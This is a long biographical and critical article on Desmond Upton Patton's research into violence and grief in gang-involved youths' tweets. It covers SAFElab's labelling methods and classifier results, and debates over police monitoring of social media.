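# Desmond Upton Patton: career and public work, from social work to the University of Pennsylvania

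## How did Patton come to study violence on social media?

Desmond Upton Patton is an American social work scholar who studies what young people living with violence write on social media, and how outsiders and software misread it. He works at the University of Pennsylvania, where he directs SAFElab, the research group he founded to study this problem using both social work and computer science. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Desmond Patton*, he is the thirty-first Penn Integrates Knowledge University Professor, a post for scholars with appointments in at least two of Penn's schools, and the Waldo E. Johnson Jr. Professor of Communication. He first researched schools, and turned to social media after some of his former research participants told him about a killing.

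Social work in the United States is primarily a profession, though it is also a field of research. Social workers practice in hospitals, schools and child welfare agencies, and their usual advanced qualification is the Master of Social Work (MSW). Academic social workers teach these practitioners and study the problems they deal with, such as poverty, child abuse and violence, mostly using methods from sociology, psychology and public health.

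Professors in any of these fields normally start as assistant professors, a probationary job. After about six years, the university decides whether to grant tenure, a permanent appointment that it can end only in unusual circumstances. Senior scholars elsewhere read the candidate's publications and write letters about them. Candidates who are denied tenure generally have to leave. Those who receive it are usually promoted to associate professor and can become full professors after a later review. Patton (2022), in *Curriculum Vitae*, lists assistant professorships at Michigan from 2012 and Columbia from 2015, tenure at Columbia in 2018 and a full professorship there in 2022. He therefore did not have tenure when he began studying social media.

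### Training

Patton started college meaning to become a lawyer. According to García, in *Desmond Patton and the Science of Being Human*, a profile for Penn's news service, a course in cultural anthropology drew him away, although he doubted that anthropologists could find jobs. He took his BA in anthropology and political science in 2004 at the University of North Carolina at Greensboro. (Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, in *Desmond U. Patton, PhD, MSW*, puts the degree at Chapel Hill, another campus of the same state system. His CV, Penn's Annenberg School for Communication and Columbia News, in its *Faculty Q&A*, all point to Greensboro.)

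His honors thesis there resembled much of his later work. Greensboro ran a support group that recruited high-achieving Black men as freshmen and helped them through their four years. Patton attended the meetings as the group's anthropologist and interviewed the members about what worked. He told Columbia News that what helped was advice from people who had been through the same experience and a "dual sense of self" that let a student move between settings and be at home in each. He chose to study successful students because so much research focused on young men who did badly.

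He then earned an MSW from Michigan in 2006 and a PhD in social service administration from the University of Chicago in 2012. In Chicago, he spent two years following young African American men from eighth grade into high school to see how they coped with the transition, which many students struggle with. "What I saw in the two years I followed them was violence," he told Columbia News. All of them had encountered it more than once, and some had suddenly lost a best friend.

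For his dissertation, Patton returned to high-achieving students. He followed 20 young men at a Chicago charter school, a publicly funded school that operates outside the ordinary district system, and asked how they got through both their neighborhoods and their classes. Neurotree's *Desmond U. Patton, Ph.D*, an entry in a user-edited database, lists the dissertation's title as *Connected, known and protected* and the adviser as Melissa Roderick. Roderick's role is plausible because, according to his CV, Patton worked on a 2008 report on Chicago high schools on which she was lead author.

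*Hardiness Scripts* (Patton, Miller and colleagues, 2016) contains the fullest published account of the design. It reports on 18 students and appears to draw on the same fieldwork. The abstract printed with the article belongs to a different study, with thirteen participants of both sexes, so the methods section is the more reliable source. The students were 14 to 18 years old and had a grade point average of at least 2.5, at a school where the average for boys was about 2.0. Each gave two interviews of roughly 45 minutes during the 2009–2010 school year, and four gave a third. The first interview covered the neighborhood and the people who helped. The second covered a particular violent event, including who was there, why the student thought it had happened and what he did afterwards.

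Patton learned from the dissertation that the young men could "cognitively geocode" their surroundings. They knew which streets were dangerous, what to wear on them, whom to talk to and how, as if they had "a GPS in their head," and they used the same skill to find mentors in school. They could not avoid the gangs altogether. Patton told the University of Michigan School of Social Work that the students he knew in North Lawndale, on the West Side, needed gang members to recognize and trust them, and could never act as though they were better than anyone else.

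The 2016 article applies a different idea, hardiness, to the interviews. Psychologists use the term for a set of attitudes that help a person make a stressful event manageable: a sense of purpose, a feeling of control, and a habit of seeing difficulty as a challenge. Patton and colleagues found at least one of these in 16 of the 18 students. One of the 16, Jamar, described an attack as he got off the train on his way home from math camp. He went home, did his homework and tried to forget it. The other two students credited the adults around them.

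I would put more weight on the street knowledge than on the hardiness.

The study included only boys who were doing well at a school that admitted fewer than a third of its applicants, by lottery. The interviews took place in the English department chair's office. Because the study did not include boys with the same attitudes but worse grades, it cannot show whether hardiness helped anyone succeed.

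### The feud and the 2013 paper

The University of Michigan hired Patton in 2012 as an assistant professor in its School of Social Work and its School of Information. In its announcement, the School of Social Work described him as a scholar of African American male development who would continue his research in Flint and Detroit, but it did not mention social media.

Patton began studying violence on social media after several young men from his dissertation, with whom he had stayed in touch, alerted him to a Twitter quarrel between two well-known Chicago rappers. He told Singer (2018), host of the Social Work Podcast, that one of the rappers grew tired of the argument, posted his location, invited the other to meet him there, and was dead at that spot within three hours. Patton named nobody in the interview, but the details fit the feud between Chief Keef, then 17, and a young rapper known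 as Lil JoJo, who died in September 2012.

*Internet banging* (Patton, Eschmann and Butler, 2013), out by January of that year, named a practice that newspapers in Chicago, New York and elsewhere had begun to report. People with apparent gang ties were using Twitter, Facebook and YouTube to advertise their affiliation, boast of violence, threaten rivals and contact gang members in other cities. Patton's co-authors, Robert Eschmann and Dirk Butler, were both at Chicago's school of social service administration.

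Their argument starts with earlier research, most of which treated online hostility as something that stayed online, because people lose their inhibitions when they feel anonymous there and recover them in company. The paper gives the example of a small city where, after a run of violent crimes, residents filled a discussion board with racist calls for vigilante justice but behaved peacefully at a town hall meeting on the same subject. By contrast, gang members' online threats seemed to lead to violence on the street.

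To explain this, the three authors borrowed the idea of "adaptive structuration," meaning that people use a technology for purposes its makers never intended. They argued that social media had become a place to win or destroy street credibility. The demand for such a place had grown since the late 1960s, as factory jobs left the cities, government support shrank, and many urban men lost the ordinary means of earning respect. Some built an identity on toughness instead. Hip hop had once served as proof of that toughness. After the murders of Tupac Shakur and Biggie Smalls in the 1990s, however, rappers began settling disputes in songs, and a performer could talk tough without having to back it up. People then came to judge who was real through online videos that exposed such performers as fakes.

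The theory is ambitious but rests on very little evidence. Patton and his co-authors relied on press reports, including one on 43 gang members whom New York police arrested after boasts on Twitter about fatal shootings. They also used the Chief Keef feud and a handful of videos, including one in which a man beats another over his tweets while friends look on. They interviewed no one and drew no systematic sample of posts. They called the article conceptual and conceded that the link between hip hop's change and online threats "has not been empirically tested." They also raised, but did not rule out, the more ordinary explanation that people who would have been violent anyway had simply gained internet access.

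Relying on the news is also a problem because reporters write about the tweet that precedes a killing and have no reason to write about the thousands that don't. Patton later told Singer that in a study of 8 million tweets from gang-involved users in Detroit, only 4% concerned crime and violence, though that 4% could be quite threatening. He and his colleagues had expected a higher share.

Little of the paper's caution reached the public. Publicists and journalists took up the image in its first sentence, "Gang members carry guns and twitter accounts." A University of Michigan press release, *Internet banging*, described gang members who had "armed themselves" with social media sites. Two years later a Michigan Public radio piece, also titled *Internet banging* (2015), introduced them as "armed with Twitter and Facebook."

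### Gakirah Barnes

Patton was still at Michigan when he began to look into the case of Gakirah Barnes, a 17-year-old from Chicago who was shot dead on April 11, 2014. Patton, Lane and colleagues (2016), in *Gang violence on the digital street*, tell her story largely from an article in the *Guardian*. She grew up in Woodlawn, on the South Side. A gunman killed her father before her first birthday, and at 14 she became involved with a faction of the Gangster Disciples, one of the city's large gangs. She was rumored to have shot or killed as many as 20 rivals. The *Guardian* called her the "teen queen of Chicago's gangland," while her mother called her a protector. She had posted more than 27,000 tweets in under two and a half years.

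The researchers collected what Barnes wrote, and what others wrote to her or about her account, between March 29 and April 17, 2014. A Chicago police officer shot and killed her friend Rassan "Lil B" Patterson on the first day of that period, and Barnes herself died about a week before it ended. After removing retweets and advertising, the researchers had 408 messages, which they read by hand because they expected software to fail on the mixture of slang, gang references and local names. Patton told Columbia News that a young person had to explain to him the name "Lamron", which is "Normal" spelled backwards and refers to Normal Street, a rival gang's territory. The team also gathered 2,142 messages by and to the five people who wrote to Barnes most often.

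Patton and colleagues found conflict between groups, retaliation and the pursuit of status in the tweets, the same three processes that criminologists had described in street gangs. After Patterson's death, Barnes wrote, "Police took my homie I dedicate my life 2 his revenge." After Barnes's own death, her friends threatened the gang they blamed, and rivals celebrated. Two habits seemed specific to Twitter. Users tagged several members of an opposing gang in a single threat, and they named streets, either to claim their own or to insult someone else's. The researchers saw that naming a street might draw rivals to a meeting or warn them to stay away.

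The article covers one account and the people around it, and the authors say they cannot connect any particular threat to a particular act of violence. They still suggest that outreach workers might receive alerts about threats in their area and step in, provided somebody first works out how to protect the privacy and free speech of young people whom the authorities have long mistreated.

Patton told García that he began with the newspapers' view of Barnes as an assassin, and that "she forced me to reckon with her humanity in her Twitter posts." He noticed how gently she wrote to her girlfriend and her friends. He told Singer that his team had been "asking the wrong question" by looking for the words that explained her threats. He now thought the aggression had started with her mourning. After Patterson's death she wrote that the pain was unbearable, and a day later she would post something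 angrier. Members of the opposing gang mocked her grief, she answered them, and the exchange escalated.

The 2016 article gives grief less attention than these interviews do. Most of it is about aggression. In a short passage on grief, Patton and his coauthors acknowledge that some tweets gave mourners relief, but warn that venting anger in public can produce more of it. The 408 messages could not show that grief generally comes first, because the collection starts on the day of a friend's death, so mourning would appear early in it whatever usually sets off a threat. Patton's new reading was a hypothesis. It shaped the classifiers (programs that learn from hand-labeled examples) that he and computer scientists later trained on such tweets, and it is the basis for the book on Barnes that he went on to plan.

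Patton told García that some of the people around him had warned him, "You're not going to get tenure doing this work," and had said that nobody used AI for such things and that there was no violence on social media to study. He said he had no mentor, because no one else in social work was doing this research, and that he began to take the doubts to heart. He gave no names or dates, and people who succeed tend to remember their doubters. But the warning about tenure was reasonable for an assistant professor, because tenure depends on letters from established specialists, and in 2013 a social worker who studied gang threats on Twitter had hardly any specialists to ask.

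## What is SAFElab, and what did its research find?

Patton moved to Columbia in 2015. He told Columbia News that he started collaborating with data scientists, the specialists he had lacked at Michigan, as soon as he arrived. He founded SAFElab in Columbia's School of Social Work. Its members read young people's posts and label them by hand, and computer scientists train software on the labels.

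Patton must have founded the lab between 2015 and October 2017, but the exact date is uncertain. In his 2022 CV, he dates his directorship "2022-present", but he gives the same dates for several other Columbia roles and also lists an October 2017 lecture on "Gang violence intervention work in the SAFElab." The 2016 Columbia News interview links to the lab's page, but Columbia updated the interview in 2019 and may have added the link then.

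Patton wrote in The Trace (2017) that social workers helped him decode what teenagers were saying, while data scientists looked for patterns that might lead to violence. Master's students in social work did much of the labeling. William Frey, a doctoral student Patton mentored, co-wrote most of the studies described below. The lab also hired young people and outreach workers from Chicago to interpret posts. The main computer scientists were Kathleen McKeown, then director of Columbia's Data Science Institute, and Owen Rambow. Both worked on software that processes human language.

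### Labeling the tweets

Patton gave Columbia News an example of the kind of exchange he wanted software to detect. Someone writes that he misses his best friend Johnny, and adds "RIP." A member of an opposing group replies with an obscenity and calls Johnny a nobody. More insults follow, and the two groups may end up fighting in person. A program that reads one tweet at a time is unlikely to detect the danger, because recognizing it requires knowing that Johnny is dead and which side each writer is on. Local names such as "Lamron" are hard to interpret for similar reasons.

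The collaboration's first paper, *Automatically Processing Tweets from Gang-Involved Youth* (Blevins, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2016), describes the method in the most detail. The team used a commercial tracking service to collect several thousand tweets by, to and about Gakirah Barnes. They chose 718 from the 34 days around her death in 2014 and added 102 from one week that January for testing.

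Two 18-year-old Black men from a Chicago neighborhood with high rates of violence went through the 718 tweets in a spreadsheet, noting their first impressions, the tone, the emotion and what the slang meant. The social workers then developed a set of codes from a random sample of 50 tweets and applied it to all 820. For threatening tweets, they asked what had provoked the writer, who the writer was, what the tweet and the surrounding conversation contained, how the writer had phrased it, and what happened next. The computer scientists joined the coding meetings to ask why a tweet counted as a threat, and the young men phoned in to explain their readings.

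The team ended up with 26 codes, too many for software to learn from so few tweets, so it merged them into three. "Aggression" included insults, threats, bragging, hypervigilance and challenges to authority. "Loss" included distress, sadness, loneliness and death, and "other" covered everything else. Merging the codes made the task feasible, but it put boasts and death threats under the same label.

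Two annotators labeled the January tweets independently. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.62, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Blevins and colleagues called this agreement moderate.

### Training the classifier

Standard language software did badly on these tweets. A Stanford program for identifying nouns, verbs and other parts of speech, trained on news articles, got only 34.8% of the words right in one set of the tweets. A program built for Twitter got 81.5% right, and the team's own got 89.8% after training partly on tweets they had labeled by hand. The tweets also used slang, in which "smoke," for example, could mean "kill," and slang dictionaries were not much help. The researchers translated about 400 tweets into standard English and extracted a glossary from them, which was right about 83% of the time for the words it covered, compared with 45%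 for Wiktionary.

They used the glossary to look up each word in a dictionary that scores English words for pleasantness, intensity and ease of picturing, and did the same for emojis using their official descriptions. They fed these scores, the words themselves and the parts of speech into a support vector machine, a classifier that draws a boundary between categories. The best version first separated loss and aggression tweets from all others, then sorted the loss and aggression tweets into the two categories.

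Precision is the share of flagged tweets that belong to a category, and recall is the share of the category's tweets that the program finds. The F-score combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so a program cannot score well by flagging every tweet. On the January tweets, Blevins and colleagues reported F-scores of 62.3 for aggression and 63.6 for loss, out of 100. A simpler program that used only individual words scored 48.6 and 57.8.

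The researchers reported recall of 92% for aggression and 93% for loss. Precision was below 50% for both categories, so more than half the flags were wrong. The researchers accepted this because they wanted an outreach worker to check each alert and thought a false alarm was better than a missed threat.

Those recall figures seem too high because the researchers appear to have counted only tweets that reached the second step. The first step had already missed 20% of the loss and aggression tweets. Their percentages imply that the test set had 35 aggressive tweets and that the system correctly flagged 24, a recall of about 69%. That would lower the F-score for aggression to about 56, no better than their simpler three-way classifier. Patton told Columbia News that the team could predict aggression and grief "with a high level of accuracy," which was generous even by the published figures.

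### A larger dataset, and grief mistaken for aggression

Chang, Zhong and colleagues tried again in *Detecting Gang-Involved Escalation on Social Media Using Context* (2018), using 4,936 labeled tweets and about a million unlabeled ones from 279 users in Barnes's wider network. They used the unlabeled tweets to build word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it. They also built a dictionary of aggression and loss, starting from 69 words their annotators suggested.

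Their classifier was a neural network that received each tweet along with separate summaries of what the user had posted over the previous 90 days, the emotion in the last two days' posts, and the user's past exchanges with anyone the tweet mentioned. Adding this context improved results modestly, raising the F-score for aggression from 38.2 to 42.0 and for loss from 74.3 to 75.9.

The 2016 method, retrained on the new data, scored just 33.7 for aggression. One likely reason is that about half the tweets in the earlier test expressed loss or aggression, while only 7% of the new ones were aggressive. When threats are rare, even a fairly accurate program produces many false alarms for each threat it finds. The best 2018 system missed more than half the aggressive tweets, and about six in ten of the tweets it flagged as aggressive were not.

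The network without context missed the insult when one user wrote that he was "smokin on" a man called DMoney. Recognizing the insult depends on knowing that DMoney was a dead member of a rival gang. Both the best neural network and the best support vector machine failed on a hashtag calling for a jailed friend's release because they treated it as an unknown word.

In another tweet, a user cursed while mourning a friend named Ty, and the support vector machine labeled the tweet aggression. Patton has often described this kind of error. He told García that AI mislabeled grief as aggression because its developers typically train it on mostly white, privileged English, so it cannot detect the nuances of African American English.

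That explains the failure of the Stanford program well, but it is less convincing for the tweet about Ty. The support vector machine was trained on the lab's own labeled tweets, although it also relied on a standard English emotion dictionary. Chang and colleagues attributed the error to confusion between anger and aggression, but they did not count how often such errors occurred. The neural network that used context labeled the same tweet correctly.

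They also tested embeddings trained on 1.1 million tweets in African American English, and others trained on tweets from the part of the South Side where the gangs were based. Neither did better than starting from random numbers, while embeddings trained on tweets from Barnes's network improved the average F-score by more than four points. Broader training data would probably not have been enough, since much of the vocabulary was particular to a few hundred people who knew one another.

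These classifiers are now very old technology, and their scores are a poor guide to how well the language models of 2026 would interpret the same tweets.

### Does loss come before aggression?

In *Expressions of loss predict aggressive comments on Twitter among gang-involved youth* (2018), Patton, Rambow and colleagues used 2,256 tweets from 235 users to test Patton's idea that threats grow out of mourning. The expected number of aggressive tweets rose by 13% the day after a tweet expressing loss (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 23%) and by 21% two days after (12 to 30%). They found no effect from the third day on. They suggested that outreach workers could use those two days to offer grief counseling.

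The estimates come from a statistical model that accounts for how aggressive each user usually is. The researchers also shuffled the order of the tweets 1,000 times to test whether the observed sequences could have arisen by chance. In this test, they found clear evidence that aggressive tweets followed aggressive tweets and that loss tweets followed loss tweets, but none that users moved from loss to aggression from one tweet to the next, at least within 24 hours.

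Only 25 of the 235 users ever made that move. The dataset was also an enlarged version of the one that had suggested the idea, so the test was hardly independent. A killing could make someone sad on Monday and angry on Wednesday without the sadness causing the anger. This may not matter much to a counselor, since a tweet about loss would still be a useful warning.

The study measured tweets, not violence. García, describing a related paper by Patton, wrote that expressions of loss "prefigured street violence." But *A human-machine partnered approach for identifying social media signals* (2020), a later study of grief in Chicago gang territories, cited the 13% and 21% figures and noted that no research had yet established precisely how aggressive posts relate to offline violence.

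### Who should do the labeling?

What the software learned depended on the labels, so the lab also studied the people who assigned them. Frey, Patton and colleagues (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Inclusion*, argued for employing formerly gang-involved young people as domain experts and using their knowledge to help train other annotators and the software.

The following year, *Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations* (Patton, Blandfort and colleagues, 2019) compared how two domain experts and two social work students annotated 1,851 tweets with images. A Chicago violence prevention organization had recommended the experts, an outreach worker in her late twenties and a community member in his early twenties. The researchers deliberately gave the experts no definition of aggression or loss. The students trained in several stages, which included observing 20 of the Twitter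 users for a week and practicing on 100 posts.

The two students' labels for aggression had a correlation of 0.23, compared with 0.54 for the two experts. The students agreed more on loss, with a correlation of 0.82 compared with the experts' 0.66. With only two people in each group, these differences could easily reflect the individuals. Agreement also does not make a label correct, and the experts admitted to choosing some labels by accident.

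The interviews are better evidence for employing the experts, who knew more than a student was likely to learn in two weeks. One expert recognized a handmade card as the kind people send from prison, and labeled the image as loss. Both recognized a set of drawn faces as local rappers who had been killed. They could also tell whether someone was "throwing up" a gang's hand sign to claim membership or "throwing down" the sign as an insult.

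Outsiders can easily misread pictures of guns. Of the 1,851 images in the lab's collection, 560 contained guns. For *Guns on social media* (2019), Patton, Frey and Michael Gaskell asked social work students and formerly gang-involved outreach workers to label them. According to the abstract in SAFELab's *Publications*, the two groups perceived the guns differently in important ways, and people posted the images for a variety of reasons.

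The sociologist Forrest Stuart, who did fieldwork with young people in Chicago, thought that posting photographs with guns could be an attempt to avoid violence, a motive an outsider would probably miss. He told Stanford News (2019) that a young man called Tevin had posted photographs of himself with a borrowed pistol over a week, so that he would seem to have had it for longer.

The lab turned these lessons into a standard procedure, Contextual Analysis of Social Media (CASM). An annotator writes down a first interpretation of a post, examines the post again along with its author, the author's friends and events in the neighborhood, and then assigns a label. The team settles disagreements before the data scientists receive the labels.

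In a 2020 paper on CASM, Patton, Frey, McKeown and three co-authors compared a classifier trained on CASM labels with one trained on labels generated automatically from the content of posts. According to the abstract on SAFELab's list, the CASM labels did better, and the researchers concluded that these labels captured information missing from the words alone. That seems likely, but the comparison does not separate the benefits of recording context from those of having people label posts carefully. A fairer test would have included people who labeled the same posts without the extra steps. The researchers also asked whether a better classifier would help or harm gun violence prevention.

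### Was Patton the first?

García's profile for Penn is wrong, at least as stated, to call Patton "the first scholar to look at social media and violence using artificial intelligence." Blevins and colleagues themselves cited a 2015 paper by Sanjaya Wijeratne and others at Wright State University in Ohio, who had designed a system for monitoring gangs on social media that used existing software to detect sentiment.

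In 2016 Balasuriya, Wijeratne and colleagues, from the same group, published *Finding Street Gang Members on Twitter*. They trained classifiers on the profiles of 400 gang members and 2,865 other users, and the best one had an F-score of 77.6 for gang members. Blevins and colleagues noted that the 2015 system did not account for the particular language and culture of gangs. In their own project, young people from Chicago explained the tweets before anyone trained the software. The narrower claim that Patton deserves credit for this step, and for treating grief as something worth detecting, is more plausible.

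### Could the police use it?

Balasuriya and colleagues at Wright State argued that law enforcement needed better tools to watch gangs on social media, citing Patton's work on internet banging as evidence that gangs used it to promote themselves. To find gang members, they searched for hashtags including #RIPDaGuys and #FreeDaGuys, which people used to mourn dead friends or support jailed ones. Patton's lab would have labeled many such posts as loss. The Wright State researchers acknowledged that gang members' relatives used the same hashtags, and they checked each profile by hand before adding it to their data.

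The most serious objection to SAFElab's software is that detectives, as well as outreach workers, could use it to find threats. Stuart told Stanford News that the Chicago police and the FBI were already adding people to gang databases solely because of what they posted. He had found that most challenges on social media never led to violence offline.

The lab's tolerance for false alarms would make this worse. An outreach worker who follows up a false alarm loses an afternoon, or perhaps starts a useful conversation, but a false alarm sent to the police could put a teenager on a list. Balasuriya and colleagues, who had police use in mind, preferred missing some gang members to mislabeling other people.

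Chang, Patton and their colleagues listed misidentified tweets, more police involvement and loss of privacy as risks. They removed names from the tweets they published and altered the wording so nobody could search for the originals. They encrypted the collection, required researchers who wanted the tweet IDs to sign an agreement on how they would use them, and left it to violence prevention organizations to decide whether and when to involve the police.

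These precautions came two years after Blevins and colleagues had named Barnes, printed her Twitter handle and linked to their dataset in the paper. Since the later collections grew out of her contacts, anyone who knew her account had a good idea where to look for the others. The 2018 agreement covered the data but not the code, which the researchers posted online. It could bind only those who signed it, and a police department with its own tweets could use the code without signing.

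Letting outreach organizations decide when to call the police is sensible, but it works only if they keep control of the software. A city that funds them might want access. The young people who wrote the tweets had no say. The university's ethics board had exempted the 2018 research from its usual review, and the tweets were public.

The benefits remained hypothetical. Columbia's Social Intervention Group said in its profile of Patton that an online tool for detecting aggression was still in development, and Chang and colleagues wrote that they planned to design one with the community. Neither they nor Blevins and colleagues tested whether alerts helped outreach workers prevent violence.

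## What did he do at Columbia and Harvard beyond the laboratory?

Patton joined Columbia's School of Social Work in 2015 as an assistant professor, with a courtesy appointment in sociology. The school announced his tenure in November 2018 and credited him with 30 papers in three years, 17 of them as first author.

The statement also mentioned the Deborah K. Padgett Early Career Achievement Award, which the Society for Social Work and Research gave him in January 2018. According to Boston College, the society honored his influence on how researchers understand the links between traditional gang violence and threats on social media. The award suggests that other social work scholars had come to take his subject seriously. In Columbia School of Social Work's *SSWR Names Desmond Patton as Fellow*, he recalled that he had also started an interest group on technology within the society.

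### Deanships and the Data Science Institute

In 2019 Patton became associate dean for curriculum innovation and academic affairs and director of the Master of Social Work program at Columbia's School of Social Work. Columbia also chose him as one of 14 Provost Leadership Fellows for 2019 to 2021, according to the school's *Desmond Patton Named a Provost Leadership Fellow*. The fellowship prepares professors for senior administrative jobs. In 2021 he became senior associate dean, with the same responsibilities. He was promoted to full professor in 2022, months before he left for Penn.

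Patton became a faculty affiliate of Columbia's Data Science Institute in 2015, one of many professors across the university who took part in its research. In June 2021 the institute made him its associate director of diversity, equity and inclusion, an administrative post. He explained his plans in Columbia School of Social Work's *Desmond Patton Assumes Diversity Role at Columbia's Data Science Institute* (2021). He wanted the institute's researchers to consider race and bias in all their academic work, and planned to develop guidelines to help them. He also planned a lecture series and a fellowship on race and data science, and mentoring to attract a wider range of students and faculty.

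Patton hoped Columbia would become a leading place for critical discussion of race and data science, but said "we are nowhere near that." He had about a year to work on it before he moved. The plan also relied on persuasion, since guidelines alone do not stop a researcher from using a biased dataset.

### Teaching

The Columbia courses Patton lists include advocacy and contemporary social issues from 2015, an introduction to emerging media and technology from 2020, and design justice from 2021.

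The introduction was the required course in a new minor that he directed with Courtney Cogburn, a colleague who explored using virtual reality to build empathy and an understanding of racial inequality. Columbia School of Social Work's *Launch of New Social Work Minor* (2019) calls the minor "Emerging Technology, Media, and Society," though Patton's CV puts "media" first. Students took at least two more courses, and the school's recommendations included statistics with Python programming, communications policy, and data science and public policy. The Python course was optional, so a student could complete the minor without writing any code.

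That makes sense if the aim was to train social workers who could question engineers, which is roughly how Patton described it. He told TPInsights that he wanted graduates to have "input and a voice" in how companies develop technology, and he expected some to find well-paid jobs at firms such as Facebook and Google. Three courses are little preparation for such a job, and a new hire who had taken them would still depend on the engineers to explain what a system did.

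Patton's other project was for high school students. In 2017 he started a summer program called the Digital Scholars Lab. He later adopted the model of AI4ALL, a nonprofit that tries to widen access to AI careers, and told the nonprofit that he did so to reach students beyond New York City and give them fuller training in AI. He and Augustin Chaintreau, a computer scientist, ran the first Columbia session for three weeks in July 2019, with 20 places.

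The students studied machine learning and Python in the mornings and heard guest speakers in the afternoons. On the day they learned the difference between supervised and unsupervised learning, a formerly incarcerated speaker described facing a case that police had built partly with social media, according to Columbia University's *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Artificial Intelligence*. One student, Genesis Lopez, had worked on the mechanical side of her school's robotics team and left the program confident that she could also write code for the team. Her account is encouraging, but it can't show whether the program brought more young people of color into AI. To find out, Columbia would have to follow the students for years and compare them with similar applicants who did not get in.

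### Harvard

Patton's first post at Harvard was a one-year fellowship, from 2017 to 2018, at the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, which studies how digital technology affects public life. The center announced that he would write papers on how social media posts by young people in Chicago related to grief, trauma and gang violence. His 2018 publications fit that plan and include a study of grief on Twitter and the paper on whether loss comes before aggression.

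He also took part in the center's work on online speech. In October 2017 he and three others wrote an article about how Facebook regulated the posts of its two billion users, after the center hosted the executive responsible for the company's moderation policies.

When the fellowship ended in 2018, Patton stayed on as a faculty associate while keeping his job at Columbia. In 2019 he was also a fellow at the Carr Center for Human Rights Policy, in Harvard's Kennedy School. By then he was making one argument about the police and another about technology companies to audiences well outside social work.

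### Is online monitoring a new stop and frisk?

Under stop and frisk, New York police officers stopped pedestrians, questioned them and searched them for weapons. Most of the people stopped were Black or Latino. A federal court ruled in 2013 that the city's use of the practice was unconstitutional. In "Stop and Frisk Online" (2017), Patton and five co-authors argued that police had kept the same habits when monitoring social media. One co-author, the journalist Rose Hackman, had made the comparison in the *Guardian* two years earlier.

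They start from the premise that police learn whom to suspect from a wider society that associates Black men with crime. They also draw on what scholars call "context collapse," which happens when a message meant for one audience reaches another. A hand sign on Facebook might be a joke between friends or a show of loyalty to a neighborhood, but an officer who doesn't know the people involved may take it as proof of gang membership. Finally, people can't see the police monitoring them online. A man whom an officer searches on the street knows it and can complain, but someone whose posts the police have read for years may find out only when they arrest him.

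The paper's main example was a 2014 raid on public housing in Harlem, in which police arrested 103 alleged gang members after monitoring their posts for four years. The paper also cited a study of seven Harlem conspiracy indictments in which nearly half of the evidence came from social media (48% in one part of the paper and 46% in another). White people made up 1% of the 20,000 people listed in the New York police gang database in August 2013.

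The paper focused mostly on Jelani Henry, a young man from Harlem whom police arrested in 2012 on two counts of attempted murder. Prosecutors called him a known gang member, citing his photographs and posts he had "liked." He spent 19 months in the Rikers Island jail, nine of them in solitary confinement, and refused a plea deal before prosecutors dropped the charges without explanation. The paper contrasted him with Dylann Roof, the white man who killed nine people at a Black church in Charleston in 2015 and had published a racist manifesto without drawing police attention.

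Annenberg School for Communication's *Is Social Media Surveillance the Virtual Stop-and-Frisk?* fairly describes the article as a framework. The cases show that monitoring can do serious harm, but they are poor evidence of how often police choose whom to watch because of race. Henry and Roof lived in different states, under different police departments, and Roof did not belong to a neighborhood crew that local officers were following. The article also does not make clear what other evidence prosecutors had against Henry, so it is hard to tell how much his Facebook activity contributed to his detention.

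The database figure is more troubling. The authors answered the obvious objection, that few of New York's gang members are white, by saying that white people make up a large share of gang members nationally, which reveals little about New York. A proper test would compare how often the police followed up on white and Black users who had posted similar things. Only the police have the records for that, so the secrecy the authors complained about also makes their claim hard to check.

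Police officials defended monitoring social media. Raymond Kelly, then New York's police commissioner, said that attention to social media, along with other methods, had saved lives, "mostly young minority men." Dermot Shea, the city's chief of detectives, compared public social media to public places, which the police patrol. In a 2021 follow-up in Tech Policy Press, *Recommendations to End Virtual Stop and Frisk Policing on Social Media*, Patton and two co-authors replied to Shea that the police had not patrolled the physical streets fairly, and that just liking or commenting on a post could put a person in the gang database.

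Shea's comparison is the strongest argument for monitoring, since nobody expects an officer to ignore a threat made in public. It applies less well to what happened in Harlem, because an officer on patrol sees what happens while he is there and doesn't keep four years of a teenager's conversations. Kelly's claim about lives saved is weaker, because shootings and murders had already fallen to their lowest level in four decades when his department began its campaign against neighborhood crews. "Stop and Frisk Online" went too far the other way in claiming that the extra officers did nothing to reduce crime.

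The article's recommendations were milder than its title. It called on the police to explain citizens' rights more clearly, work with academics and residents to interpret posts, and share what they knew with violence prevention groups, but not to stop monitoring. Patton's position could therefore look inconsistent to outsiders. According to the Berkman Klein Center's 2019 summary of a Columbia article, he thought law enforcement should analyze posts about grief and stress to prevent violence. The wording was the center's, and he may have put it more carefully.

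His funding involved a similar tension. In August 2017, Columbia School of Social Work reported that he and McKeown had received half a million dollars from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to compare how gangs and ISIS recruited online (*Assistant Professor Desmond Patton Receives Harvard University's Berkman Klein Center Fellowship*). "Stop and Frisk Online," also published in 2017, criticized the New York police for spying on Muslims. It is fair to ask who would use the results of the DARPA study, though a researcher can study recruitment and still object to blanket surveillance.

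### The Supreme Court briefs

An amicus brief in the Supreme Court case *Elonis v. United States* also cited Patton's research on internet banging, according to the Social Intervention Group. People outside a case submit such briefs to inform the judges, and the citation does not mean that the justices relied on his research. The case concerned a man who had posted violent messages on Facebook, some in the form of rap lyrics. Patton's research was relevant because he had shown how much the meaning of a threat depends on who is reading it. In 2015 the Court overturned the man's conviction because the jury had considered only how a reasonable person would understand the posts, not his state of mind.

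Patton had a more direct part in *Carpenter v. United States*, a case about whether police needed a warrant to get records of where a person's phone had been. He reviewed and signed an August 2017 brief supporting the defendant, led by the Data & Society Research Institute. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that police generally do need a warrant. The decision did not cover posts that anyone can read, so it largely did not affect the monitoring he had criticized.

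### Why would an AI team need a social worker?

Patton's second argument came from his own lab's difficulty interpreting tweets. *Research summary* (Heath, 2020) describes an article in which Patton proposed that technology companies appoint a "Chief Social Work Officer" and put as much effort into filling the role as into hiring engineers. This person would ask whether a company should build a system at all, and who should help decide. The people affected by the system would first define the problem, and could then change or veto the proposed solution.

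His example was a Google project that temporarily hired homeless people to help collect face scans, so that the company's facial recognition would work on a wider range of faces. Google presented the project as a way to make AI fairer, but it did nothing about homelessness. Patton thought a social worker would probably have noticed the contradiction at the start.

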